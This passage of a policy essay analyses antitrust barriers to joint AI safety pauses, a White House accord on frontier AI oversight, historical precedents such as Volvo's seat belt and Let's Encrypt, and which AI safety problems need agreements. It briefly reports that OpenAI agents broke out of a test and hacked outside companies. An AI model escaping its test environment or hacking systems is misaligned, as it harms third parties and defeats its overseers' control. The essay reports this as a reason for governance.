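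### Why a shared delay differs in law from a shared method

Suppose two developers both plan to launch a model in June. If they exchange methods for detecting deception and keep that date, their customers get the models on time, and the models are probably better. If they agree to wait until September instead, their customers go three months without a product they would have bought, and neither company risks losing them to the other in the meantime.

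Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts usually judge joint research by weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. They condemn some other agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without this weighing. A court might treat a safety pause more leniently than an ordinary cartel, but the pause would still be an agreement between competitors to hold back what they sell.

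Good intentions may not protect developers much under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, and a defendant could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

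The case for pacing is uncomfortably close to that argument, since it holds that competition makes developers careless. Developers might do better to argue that a delay gives their customers a better product. But much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people who are not their customers, and that benefit is harder to count under a law about markets.

Legal uncertainty can discourage even an agreement that a court would eventually allow. In the earlier game, when the safety measure costs 3, each developer gets 7 if both adopt it and 5 if neither does, so a joint promise is worth 2 to each. If signing carries a 10% chance of a legal bill of 25, the expected bill is 2.5, which is more than the promise is worth, so neither developer signs. The bill could be very large, because successful private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. Felstead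 argues in Lawfare that both real and perceived uncertainty of this kind discourage safety cooperation, and that a coordinated pause raises the problem "in its sharpest form".

The September lawsuit is a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people in the same position. Scripps News identified Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google as defendants. They are the four companies whose leaders had backed pacing on 12 September.

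To succeed, the plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they think alike. A chief executive who writes that a competitor is right has not promised that competitor anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must include facts that suggest an actual agreement, and cannot rest on rivals' similar behaviour alone.

The statements of 12 September were vague, which makes them weak evidence of an illegal agreement but also nearly useless as mutual commitments. A promise with a date, a limit on training and a penalty for cheating would reassure rivals much more, but it would also be the kind of evidence a plaintiff would look for.

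### The dispute over an exemption

Some developers and senators wanted Congress to exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. An exemption that covered only the exchange of safety methods and warnings would remove a fairly small risk, and it would not change whether developers could legally agree to slow down together. Amodei's plan would need an exemption for agreements about the pace of development, or a government that set the pace.

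Altman did not think companies should wait. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI could address safety without new legislation or an antitrust exemption. He is right about many measures. OpenAI had paused some of its own training in August, and it could admit evaluators without anyone's permission. But Amodei was asking for help with a limit that several companies would accept together.

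Lawyers who think existing law leaves enough room for cooperation can point to several kinds that it allows. Companies can publish methods and independently decide to adopt the same ones. A 1984 law, which Congress later broadened, requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures and limits the damages against ventures that notify the government. Companies can also lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition among them. These freedoms cover tool releases, much work on common tests and a joint campaign for regulation. They offer much less protection to companies that agree with each other to delay their products.

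Officials including the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce federal antitrust law, suspected the companies of protecting their own interests. An agreed slowdown could let today's leaders keep their customers while spending less on the next generation of models. If the agreement also made it harder for new companies to compete, the leaders might keep their positions for years.

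But an agreement that raises companies' profits is not necessarily bad for the public. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also earn more when both pace themselves, so an honest safety agreement and a self-serving one could both raise profits. The terms would be better evidence of which kind it is. An agreement that slows the leaders at least as much as newcomers, leaves prices alone and lets an outsider decide when it ends would be difficult to use as a cartel.

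Other critics prefer public rules to private agreements. If Congress orders every developer to delay a dangerous model, the companies don't need to agree with each other, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. Congress can also set penalties for developers that disobey, and voters can remove legislators who set the limit badly. Developers that negotiated their own limit would be deciding how much danger other people should accept.

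### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nvidia mainly supplies chips to the other companies.

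The text, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under the commitment, each company should set up four layers of control and auditing.

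The layer closest to the models is internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that the models do not hack into systems or enter them "in unintended ways". An internal team then checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

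The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them either way. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Most public companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee that hears from the auditors. This helps investors compare companies because accountants follow common rules and outside auditors publish their opinions. The accord's reported terms include similar layers of oversight, but not common rules or a duty to publish the results.

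### How much coordination does the accord provide?

The table compares the accord with the four coordination goods, using the terms that Mascellino and Free Press Journal report.

| Good | What the accord supplies | Strength | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual commitments | Six companies publicly promise the same layers of control | Moderate | Penalties, and any promise to slow down |
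| Simultaneous adoption | All six sign on the same day | Weak | A common date for having the layers in place |
| Shared risk thresholds | A common list of dangers, and meetings about standards | Very weak | A level of danger at which a company must delay or stop |
| Assurance | Outside assessment and board oversight at each company | Weak | A way for rivals to learn the results |

It helps most with mutual commitments. Before September, Meta and xAI had not joined Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, and a company that did admit them could not be sure its rivals would accept the same inconvenience. Now all of them have made a similar promise to the same president. Breaking that promise would be embarrassing, and a company that falsely told customers it was keeping the promise might also face a legal claim for deception.

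But the promise is so broad that companies could keep it in very different ways. One could give an auditor permanent access to every internal model, while another could hire a firm for a week to check whether its monitoring software was switched on. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

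In the accord, companies promise to find and fix problems, but they don't say what happens to a launch if they can't fix a problem in time. Even the Seoul commitments of 2024 went further on thresholds, because they included a promise to stop.

The accord provides little assurance because information goes to each company's own leadership rather than to its rivals. If an auditor finds that Google's monitoring has failed, Google's board committee is supposed to hear about it, but Anthropic may not. Signing is also weak evidence that a company is careful. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 50% likely to be careful, and that 95% of careful companies and 85% of careless ones would sign. If the rival signs, the developer's estimate should rise only to 53%.

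Having several rivals makes this harder. Anthropic has four competitors among the signatories that develop frontier models. If each has an independent 80% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all four do is 41%. In the earlier game, Anthropic needs to be two-thirds confident in all of them when the safety measure lowers its payoff by 1. That means being about 90% confident in each. This matters most for measures that a single careless company can undermine.

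The board committee could still help inside a company. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the teams that run the controls should be able to take such a warning past the executives to independent directors. That would help the public even if rivals never learned of the warning.

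Commentators disagreed about the accord largely because they wanted different things from it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the voluntary promises need binding enforcement or federal oversight. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

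A modest document also had a legal advantage for the companies. An agreement to install controls and hire auditors does not restrict output, so it carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement to delay. The regular meetings could increase that risk if the companies began discussing launch dates or limits on training. Trump's signature would not by itself protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies did not gain immunity just because government officials had known about their arrangement and tacitly approved it.

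### From an industry agreement to a law

By November, Amodei was giving governments a larger role in his plan. In September he had described its middle step as coordination among frontier companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes that step as democratic governments and industry working together "to govern the pace of AI", and gives an early outline of possible legislation.

Three of the outline's five elements would let outsiders see more of what developers are doing: risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit the speed of development, one by stopping AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves and the other by pacing frontier development as a whole. The accord already provides for voluntary auditing, but it omits both limits on speed, which companies would also find hardest to arrange lawfully by themselves.

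A law could provide commitments, joint adoption, shared thresholds and assurance all at once. It could take effect on the same day for every developer, set a common limit, and let an inspector check compliance and impose fines. Developers that trusted the inspector would no longer need to trust their rivals. Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. These may show legislators that parts of it are workable, but they cannot show how a speed limit would work when a rival wants to break it.

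Congress would still have to decide what to measure, which the companies have not agreed on. A badly chosen limit could slow harmless work or fail to restrict dangerous work. Legislators would also depend heavily on the companies for technical advice, so Sacks's worry about regulatory capture applies to a law as well as to an exemption.

Politics is a more immediate obstacle. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Supporters of a slower pace have also started to campaign outside Washington. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

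### Developers outside an American agreement

All six signatories are American. An American law could bind them and any other developer that does business in the United States, but it could not control what a Chinese company trains in China. Amodei accepts that this limits how much democracies can slow down. He writes in his first essay that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

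The table illustrates how strict this limit is. In this example, American developers start eight months ahead, and Chinese developers keep advancing at the Americans' present speed. The Americans slow down and stay at the slower speed until their lead is gone.

| American speed after slowing | Time until the lead is gone | Progress made in that time | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 32 months | 24 months' worth | 8 months |
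| Half | 16 months | 8 months' worth | 8 months |
| Zero | 8 months | None | 8 months |

The Americans lead China by eight months, so they can delay by at most eight months in total without being overtaken, however they spread the slowdown. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than an agreement among democracies could provide within that limit.

It may be too pessimistic to assume that Chinese developers will keep progressing at a constant speed. If they learn partly from American models, they will slow down somewhat when the Americans do, and the American lead will last longer. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls, which restrict the chips that China can buy. These could lengthen the lead, but China may be less willing to negotiate about safety with a country that is trying to hold it back.

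Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks the most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Each country would give up little, and both would be safer. Agreeing to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. Both countries would have to accept a common set of tests, and probably let outsiders learn something about their best models.

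A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but preserved deterrence. The comparison makes sense for incentives, since both sides can gain from a limit that leaves their relative strength unchanged. It is weaker for verification, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show how quickly AI agents are improving the next model inside a data centre.

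The American government has taken only small steps in this direction. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected these calls even after progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. Amodei nevertheless praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline could help them warn each other about accidents and prevent dangerous misunderstandings, but it would not show how fast either was developing AI or oblige them to slow down.

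Some developers outside the accord may be easier to bring in, since Chinese companies have joined international safety promises before. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. An agreement on misuse would also need the developers of capable open-weight models in both the United States and China. Arena tested models from Thinking Machines and MiniMax, and neither company signed the accord.

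## Has free release of a safety technology been enough in other industries?

Like AI developers, competitors in other industries have received safety technologies for free. Volvo opened its three-point seat belt design to other carmakers in 1959, a nonprofit has given website owners free encryption certificates since 2015, and anyone who runs a network can download software that detects false internet routes. The three technologies spread at very different speeds, and free release was only part of the reason each one spread.

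### Volvo's seat belt

Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed a seat belt that crosses the pelvis and ribcage and fastens at a low point beside the seat. Volvo says it immediately made his patent available to every carmaker. It asked for no royalties and gained a reputation for safety, according to Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*.

American history casts doubt on the claim in Volvo's *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* that the three-point belt could "very soon" be found in virtually every car worldwide. Hanks (2016), in *U.S. Patent issued for three-point seatbelt*, notes that a 1966 law made seat belts mandatory in new American vehicles from the 1968 model year. Even then, carmakers could comply with separate lap and shoulder straps. Regulators did not require a combined belt in the front seats until the 1974 models, 15 years after Volvo opened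 the design.

Drivers also have to wear the belt. In federal surveys, only about 14% of American drivers wore one in 1984, when New York became the first state to pass a law requiring it. By 1987, after many other states had followed, the figure was about 42%, and in recent years it has been above 90%. Publicity campaigns and police checks came with the laws, so the surveys can't show how much each contributed. Free access to the design cannot explain why belt use tripled in three years, because carmakers had already had that access for 25 years.

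A seat belt protects its wearer whether or not other cars have belts, so carmakers did not need to act together. Seat belts still spread slowly because many drivers did not want to use them. A law can therefore be necessary even when a safety measure mainly benefits the person who adopts it.

Volvo's *A heritage of safety innovations* credits the company's decision to waive its patent rights with saving more than a million lives. University Volvo's *AUTOMOTIVE HISTORY 101*, a dealer's history, gives the same figure as Volvo's estimate of the lives saved by the seat belt itself, which is easier to defend. The waiver saved only the people who would have died if other carmakers had needed to pay Volvo or design a different belt, and nobody knows how many there were. It may also have helped regulators, who could require a good belt without forcing every carmaker to pay a competitor.

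### Free certificates for websites

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so nobody in between can read or alter it. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a digital file that confirms the site's identity. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) report in *Let's Encrypt* that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 for a basic one-year certificate in 2015. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and about 20% of certificates lapsed because nobody renewed them in time.

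Let's Encrypt, run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues free certificates, and its founders also published software that obtains, installs and renews them automatically. By January 2019 the service had issued 538 million.

Encryption spread quickly over the same period. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, put the encrypted share of page visits in Google's Chrome browser at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. The global share in Firefox was lower, levelling off at about 80%, according to ISRG (2025). Helme, in *The encrypted web is coming*, calculates that the encrypted share in Firefox rose by about one percentage point every four months before Let's Encrypt and by about one a month afterwards.

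Let's Encrypt was one of several efforts that encouraged websites to adopt HTTPS in those years. ISRG's director, Aas (2025), concedes in *A Note from our Executive Director*, "We can't claim all the credit". *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, lists several other efforts. Google gave encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search results, the White House required federal websites to use HTTPS, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people not to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages.

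Looking at about 141,000 sites that stayed popular throughout can partly separate some of these influences. *Let's Encrypt* gives five snapshots of these sites.

| Date | Sites without encryption | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | Not yet open |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

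Popular sites were already moving to encryption before Let's Encrypt could have made much difference. Nearly 6,000 had switched by January 2016, when only 330 used Let's Encrypt. Over the next 13 months, with free certificates available, the number without encryption fell by about 600 a month. In the 11 months after the browser warnings began, it fell by almost 1,700 a month.

This pattern suggests that the warnings mattered, as Hunt (2017) argued in *HTTPS adoption has reached the tipping point*, but does not prove it, because Let's Encrypt was also becoming easier to use and better known. But many popular sites clearly did not depend on free certificates. Aas and colleagues found that 75% of the long-popular sites using Let's Encrypt had previously had a certificate from another issuer. If the same share applies to the sites in the table, Let's Encrypt directly accounts for only about 7,600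 of the 41,780 that adopted encryption.

### Where a free tool was nearly enough

Smaller sites were different. Most of the sites that adopted Let's Encrypt had never used HTTPS before, and many belonged to people who could not have set it up themselves. About 200 hosting companies, which run websites for other people, built Let's Encrypt into their services. EFF, a digital rights group that helped create Let's Encrypt, attributes a sizeable part of the first year's growth to large hosts that made encryption the default.

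Price was decisive for these hosts. By 2019 Squarespace, one of them, had Let's Encrypt certificates for 4.9 million site addresses. At the 2015 average price, those certificates would have cost about $870 million a year before any discount. Hosts also needed automation, because nobody could install millions of certificates by hand.

For these sites, release was almost enough. Encryption made each site's visitors safer immediately, whatever other sites did. It barely slowed a modern server, so a site that adopted it lost almost nothing to its rivals, as when the competitive loss in the earlier game is close to zero. The certificates also worked in nearly every browser from the start, because IdenTrust, an issuer that browsers already trusted, had vouched for them.

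Compatibility with existing browsers was essential to the spread of Let's Encrypt, because websites could adopt it without waiting for browser makers to act. An alternative called DANE, published in 2012, also offered websites a free way to prove their identity. But websites gained nothing from it until browsers supported it, and browser makers had little reason to support it until websites used it. Seven years later, almost no websites had adopted it.

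Even with Let's Encrypt, some sites could not adopt encryption on their own. The Intercept (2014) pointed out that an encrypted page could not include content from an unencrypted source. Sites whose advertising networks did not support encryption therefore had to find new networks before they could switch.

Let's Encrypt is also an ongoing service. ISRG, which runs it, had 13 full-time staff by 2019 and has to keep its servers online and pass regular audits. A developer that posts code and moves on to other work offers much less.

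### How browser makers dealt with the rest

Chrome's figures have barely risen since about 2020, although certificates are still free. Thompson and colleagues found that for many of the organisations responsible for the remaining unencrypted traffic, switching was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention". The last few per cent still matter because an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit.

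Google therefore put more pressure on sites to use HTTPS. In October, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now asks all users by default for permission before it makes an insecure connection. Google had told site owners about the change a year earlier and expected many of the largest remaining offenders to switch to HTTPS before it took effect.

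Google can also set standards for certificates. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) describes a plan under which, on 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on an issuer's use of one older type of key. Visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning. Google could choose the standard and the date without website owners having to agree on either, because it controls the browser that much of the public uses to reach their sites.

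Browser makers also have to police the issuers. A criminal who wants a false certificate can go to the most careless issuer that browsers trust, just as someone planning a crime can choose the least protected AI model. Aas and colleagues accept that Let's Encrypt affected this problem only indirectly, since security improves only when all issuers do better. Free certificates made encryption common, but browser makers had to impose stricter rules to make certificates more trustworthy.

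### Checking internet routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, each of which announces the addresses it can reach. A network can announce someone else's addresses, by mistake or to intercept their traffic. Other networks may then send data to the wrong place, which engineers call a hijack.

In this defence, the owner of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks check announcements against these records and reject any that conflict, a process called route-origin validation. The main standard dates from 2012, and the checking software is free. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) reports that the most popular program, Routinator, has a 72% share of use.

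A network that checks routes protects its own users from some hijacks, but much of the benefit goes to the owners of the addresses, who may be on the other side of the world. APNIC's *Measuring the benefits of registering in the RPKI* (2020) explains that an owner that publishes a record gains little unless the large networks that carry its traffic enforce it.

Publishing records has become common. Records covered about half of the addresses in use in 2024 (Internet Society, 2024) and 67% of address blocks by July 2026 (Ipregistry, *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, 2026).

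Progress in checking is harder to measure. *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (Hlavacek, Shulman and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 27% of the networks measured rejected false routes, compared with 3% in a 2017 study. But two studies from 2021 had put the figure at 0.6% and 25%, so some of the apparent increase comes from better methods. Ipregistry cites a measurement in which only 12.3% of networks were fully protected.

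Partial adoption leaves large gaps. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) cites an estimate that even if 60% of networks checked routes, one common type of hijack would succeed 40% of the time. Partial adoption also creates a new danger, because a network that rejects a false route can still pass its traffic to a neighbour that accepted it. The traffic then goes to the hijacker, but nothing looks wrong in the first network's own list of routes.

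The networks with the most to gain have done most of the route checking. Hlavacek and colleagues explain that internet providers earn money by carrying traffic and lose revenue when a hijack diverts it. Small networks that carry nobody else's data have no such incentive. Around 2020, several major carriers, including AT&T, announced that they had begun rejecting false routes. Hlavacek and colleagues later found extensive evidence of checking at 9 of the 15 largest carriers.

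Because so much traffic passes through these carriers, they protect many networks that do nothing themselves. Kentik, a network monitoring company, found that false routes now spread much less widely, although few networks reject them. Free software made rejecting false routes cheaper, but it had been available for years before the big carriers acted. Operators had also drawn up voluntary norms for routing security, and customers were asking for better protection. The adoption figures cannot show how much each contributed.

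### How far the comparison applies to AI

These three cases are not a random sample, because historians write more about successful technologies than forgotten ones. Free release has therefore probably failed more often than these cases suggest. The cases also differ from AI in ways that make some problems easier and others harder.

There are only about five frontier developers, while Let's Encrypt had served 223 million domain names by 2019. Five companies can negotiate with each other, and outsiders can watch them all. But one careless developer could undo much of what the other four achieve, whereas a website that refuses to encrypt its pages leaves most of the web as safe as before.

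AI also has no obvious equivalent of a browser maker or a major carrier. Frontier developers sell many of their models directly to the public. Cloud companies and large business customers could insist on safety measures, but some of the biggest cloud companies, such as Google, also develop frontier models, so they would be enforcing rules against their own products.

AI safety tools may also have less time to spread. A test for AI models may be out of date within a year, whereas Bohlin's basic belt design has lasted more than six decades, so a carmaker that was ten years late could still install it. Encryption took about five years to become normal on the web, and after 14 years many networks still do not check routes. Software can spread faster than car parts, though, and xAI was using a tool built on Petri 2.0 within weeks of its release.

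The most important difference from AI safety is who gets hurt. An unbelted driver mostly endangers himself, and an unencrypted site mostly endangers its visitors. Route checking is more like AI safety because a careless network exposes others to harm, and route checking has spread more slowly than web encryption. But engineers can usually correct a false route within hours. American legislators required seat belts only after many thousands of people had died in crashes, but still in time to save most of those who would have died later. An AI disaster that harmed everyone might leave no one able to respond afterwards.

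## Which AI safety problems need knowledge, and which need agreements?

Millions of small websites adopted encryption once certificates were free, but most networks still do not check routes, although the software costs nothing. The difference lies mainly in who benefits from using the tool, what using it costs and whether it works before others join in. Four questions about an AI safety measure capture much of this:

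1. Would a developer adopt the measure alone if it were free?
2. Does the measure work if rivals do not adopt it?
3. Does adopting it cost time or sales that rivals can capture?
4. Can others see whether a developer has adopted it?

Releasing a free safety measure is enough when a developer would adopt it even if rivals didn't, the measure works without rivals using it, and rivals can take little business from a company that uses it. Under these conditions, it hardly matters whether outsiders can see who has adopted the measure.

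Some safety measures do little good, or lose a developer business, until its rivals adopt them too. If each developer would willingly adopt such a measure along with the rest, they need assurance that the others will. A common starting date may be enough if adoption is easy to see. Otherwise, they also need auditors or inspectors.

Enforcement is necessary when a developer would gain by skipping a safety measure even if every rival adopted it. The penalty must be larger than that gain, and someone must be able to detect cheating. Some measures benefit only the public, so developers would not want them even if they were free and every rival adopted them. An agreement among developers cannot help with these measures because no developer would propose one, but a law can require them.

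These four questions give the right answer for web encryption and route checking, but not for seat belts. Releasing Volvo's belt design was not enough, because most drivers did not fasten their belts. The questions suggest it would have been, since a carmaker could fit the belt without waiting for its competitors and anyone could see that it had. AI developers may also neglect a safety measure for reasons unrelated to their rivals, and the four questions do not cover such reasons.

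### Best efforts, weakest links and mutual restraint

Economists have studied the second question, whether a measure works without others, for decades. They had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) analysed two other cases, in which the amount depends only on the largest contribution (a "best-shot" good) or only on the smallest (a "weakest-link" good).

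Suppose five developers put 9, 6, 5, 4 and 1 units of work into safety. The sum is 25, the best effort is 9 and the weakest is 1. Three more units raise the sum to 28, whichever developer does them. If the most careful developer does them, the best effort rises to 12 but the weakest is still 1. If the least careful developer does them, the weakest effort rises to 4 but the best is still 9.

The economist Scott Barrett used these categories in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) to explain why countries provide some global goods and neglect others. He classes the knowledge of how to make polio vaccines as a best-shot good, because the whole world could use what American researchers discovered. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of countries' efforts. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort, since one infected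 country can reinfect the others. Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, in which every country gains if they all give up something each would prefer to keep doing, such as using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Tests for deception are best-shot goods, and slowing AI development is a case of mutual restraint. Safeguards against misuse are close to a weakest-link good, because criminals can choose the least protected model, but strong safeguards on other models still stop people who don't look for it. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call such intermediate cases "weaker-link" goods and find that they are common in international cooperation.

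Hirshleifer's main result is that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. Someone who shirks on a weakest-link good reduces the amount that everyone gets, including the shirker, but with a best-shot good each person can wait for somebody else to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in experiments with people, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

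AI developers may not fit this pattern. They write safety tests partly because they need them for their own models, so they have less reason to wait for one another. A careless developer saves effort and may also win customers from careful ones, which can turn a weakest-link good into a problem of mutual restraint.

The result shows that even producing knowledge may require an agreement. Suppose a research project would cost 12 and be worth 8 to the largest developer and 3 to each of four others. The total benefit is 20, but no company would pay for the project alone. Barrett gives the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, which many countries fund together. Developers could share the cost of safety research similarly. They would have to agree on who pays, but once they published the results, nobody would need to police how rivals used them.

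### Five factors that make cooperation easier

The other three questions concern incentives, which Askell and colleagues analyse with the five factors mentioned earlier. Their condition for cooperation can be written as a minimum level of trust. If a developer loses L by adopting the measure when its rival skips it, and gains G by adopting it when its rival does too, the minimum is L / (L + G). In the earlier game, this is 67% when the measure costs 1.

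The table shows how this requirement changes when each factor improves by one or two units.

| Factor | What improves | Trust needed after 1 unit | Trust needed after 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Rival seems more likely to adopt | 67% | 67% |
| Shared upside | Both adopting is worth more | 50% | 40% |
| Low exposure | Adopting alone is less costly | 50% | Almost none |
| Low advantage | Skipping alone earns less | 50% | 40% |
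| Shared downside | Both skipping is worse | 50% | Almost none |

High trust makes a developer more likely to meet the requirement but does not change it. For a distrustful developer, low exposure and shared downside have the largest effect among the other factors, because they matter when the rival skips the measure, as that developer expects. For example, a government that bought only from careful companies would reduce the exposure of a company that adopted the measure alone.

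A free tool helps with two factors because it lowers the cost of adopting a safety measure, whether or not the rival adopts it too. Askell and colleagues add that fines and legal liability make skipping a measure less attractive, whether a company does so alone or along with its rivals. Customers who pay more for safe products increase the shared upside and reduce exposure. Companies can build trust by being open about their plans and conduct, and both trust and distrust tend to reinforce themselves. A close race makes every company more tempted to skip safety measures and more worried that its rivals will.

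### Ten problems sorted

The table applies the four questions to ten problems. The answers are rough judgements about a typical frontier developer, and some would differ between companies. Interpretability methods are ways of studying what happens inside a model.

| Problem | Kind of good | Adopt alone if free? | Works alone? | What rivals can capture | Visible to others? | Main need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
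| Finding deceptive behaviour | Best effort | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly | Release |
| Interpretability methods | Best effort | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly | Release and shared funding |
| Resistance to misuse prompts | Weakest effort | Usually | Partly | Some sales | Yes | Release, then assurance |
| Biological safeguards | Weakest effort | Usually | Barely | Some sales | Mostly | Enforcement |
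| Protection of model weights | Weakest effort | Yes | Mostly | Time | Hardly | Release, then assurance for the strictest levels |
| Incident reporting | Sum of efforts | Sometimes | Partly | Customers' trust | Hardly | Enforcement |
| Readable reasoning | Mutual restraint | Some would | Partly | Sales | Partly | Assurance |
| Time for testing before release | Mutual restraint | Cannot be free | Partly | Time and sales | Partly | Assurance |
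| Limits on automated AI research | Mutual restraint | Cannot be free | Barely | Time | Hardly | Enforcement |
| Overall pace of development | Mutual restraint | Cannot be free | Barely | Time and sales | Partly | Enforcement |

The last three measures consist of going more slowly, so some delay is unavoidable. A published tool can make a month of testing more productive, but the testing still delays the developer by a month.

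Four of these placements are especially debatable.

**Biological safeguards** could be classed as a problem that releasing research can help solve, because much of the science is missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, and studies of how much models help attackers. It also calls for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that nobody can easily train it back in. One team could develop any of these and publish its method, although some biological tests contain information too sensitive to share (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

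Even a perfect filter would leave the public exposed if one developer of a capable model did not use it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. With a common crime such as fraud, every attempt that a safeguard stops reduces the harm. But one successful attack with a pandemic pathogen could kill millions of people, so the weakest safeguard matters much more.

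Enforcement may have to include help for the weakest participants. Barrett explains that eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Each country had good reason to eliminate smallpox once the others had, but some could not afford to, and voluntary donations were so small that the programme nearly failed. If a small AI company lacks good safeguards because it cannot build them, giving it a free filter will help more than fining it.

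**Incident reporting.** Accident reports also look like candidates for release because everyone can use the knowledge in them, but the company that knows about an accident is the one that the report would embarrass. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the same imbalance in preparations for AI emergencies, where the benefits are widely spread but the costs fall on a few companies.

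Barrett's chapter gives the example of SARS. Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, which prevented other countries from protecting themselves. International rules required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal obligation to report SARS.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test. But Axios reports that the agents had hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and either could have revealed the attack if OpenAI had not. A company has much less reason to report an accident that no outsider has noticed, so the law probably needs to require reporting and penalize concealment.

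Mengesha suggests a gentler approach to emergencies, in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans for particular scenarios with a public registry. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha thinks openness about such plans could help a lot even without legal commitments. That is plausible for plans, which companies can publish before anything goes wrong, but less so for accidents they would rather hide.

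**Time for testing before release.** A developer that tests for longer gives its rivals a chance to launch first, but it also benefits by finding faults before its customers do. Drug companies also gain from launching early, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of their failures. AI developers face weaker versions of these pressures, so many of them might accept a few more weeks of testing without enforcement if they knew their rivals would too.

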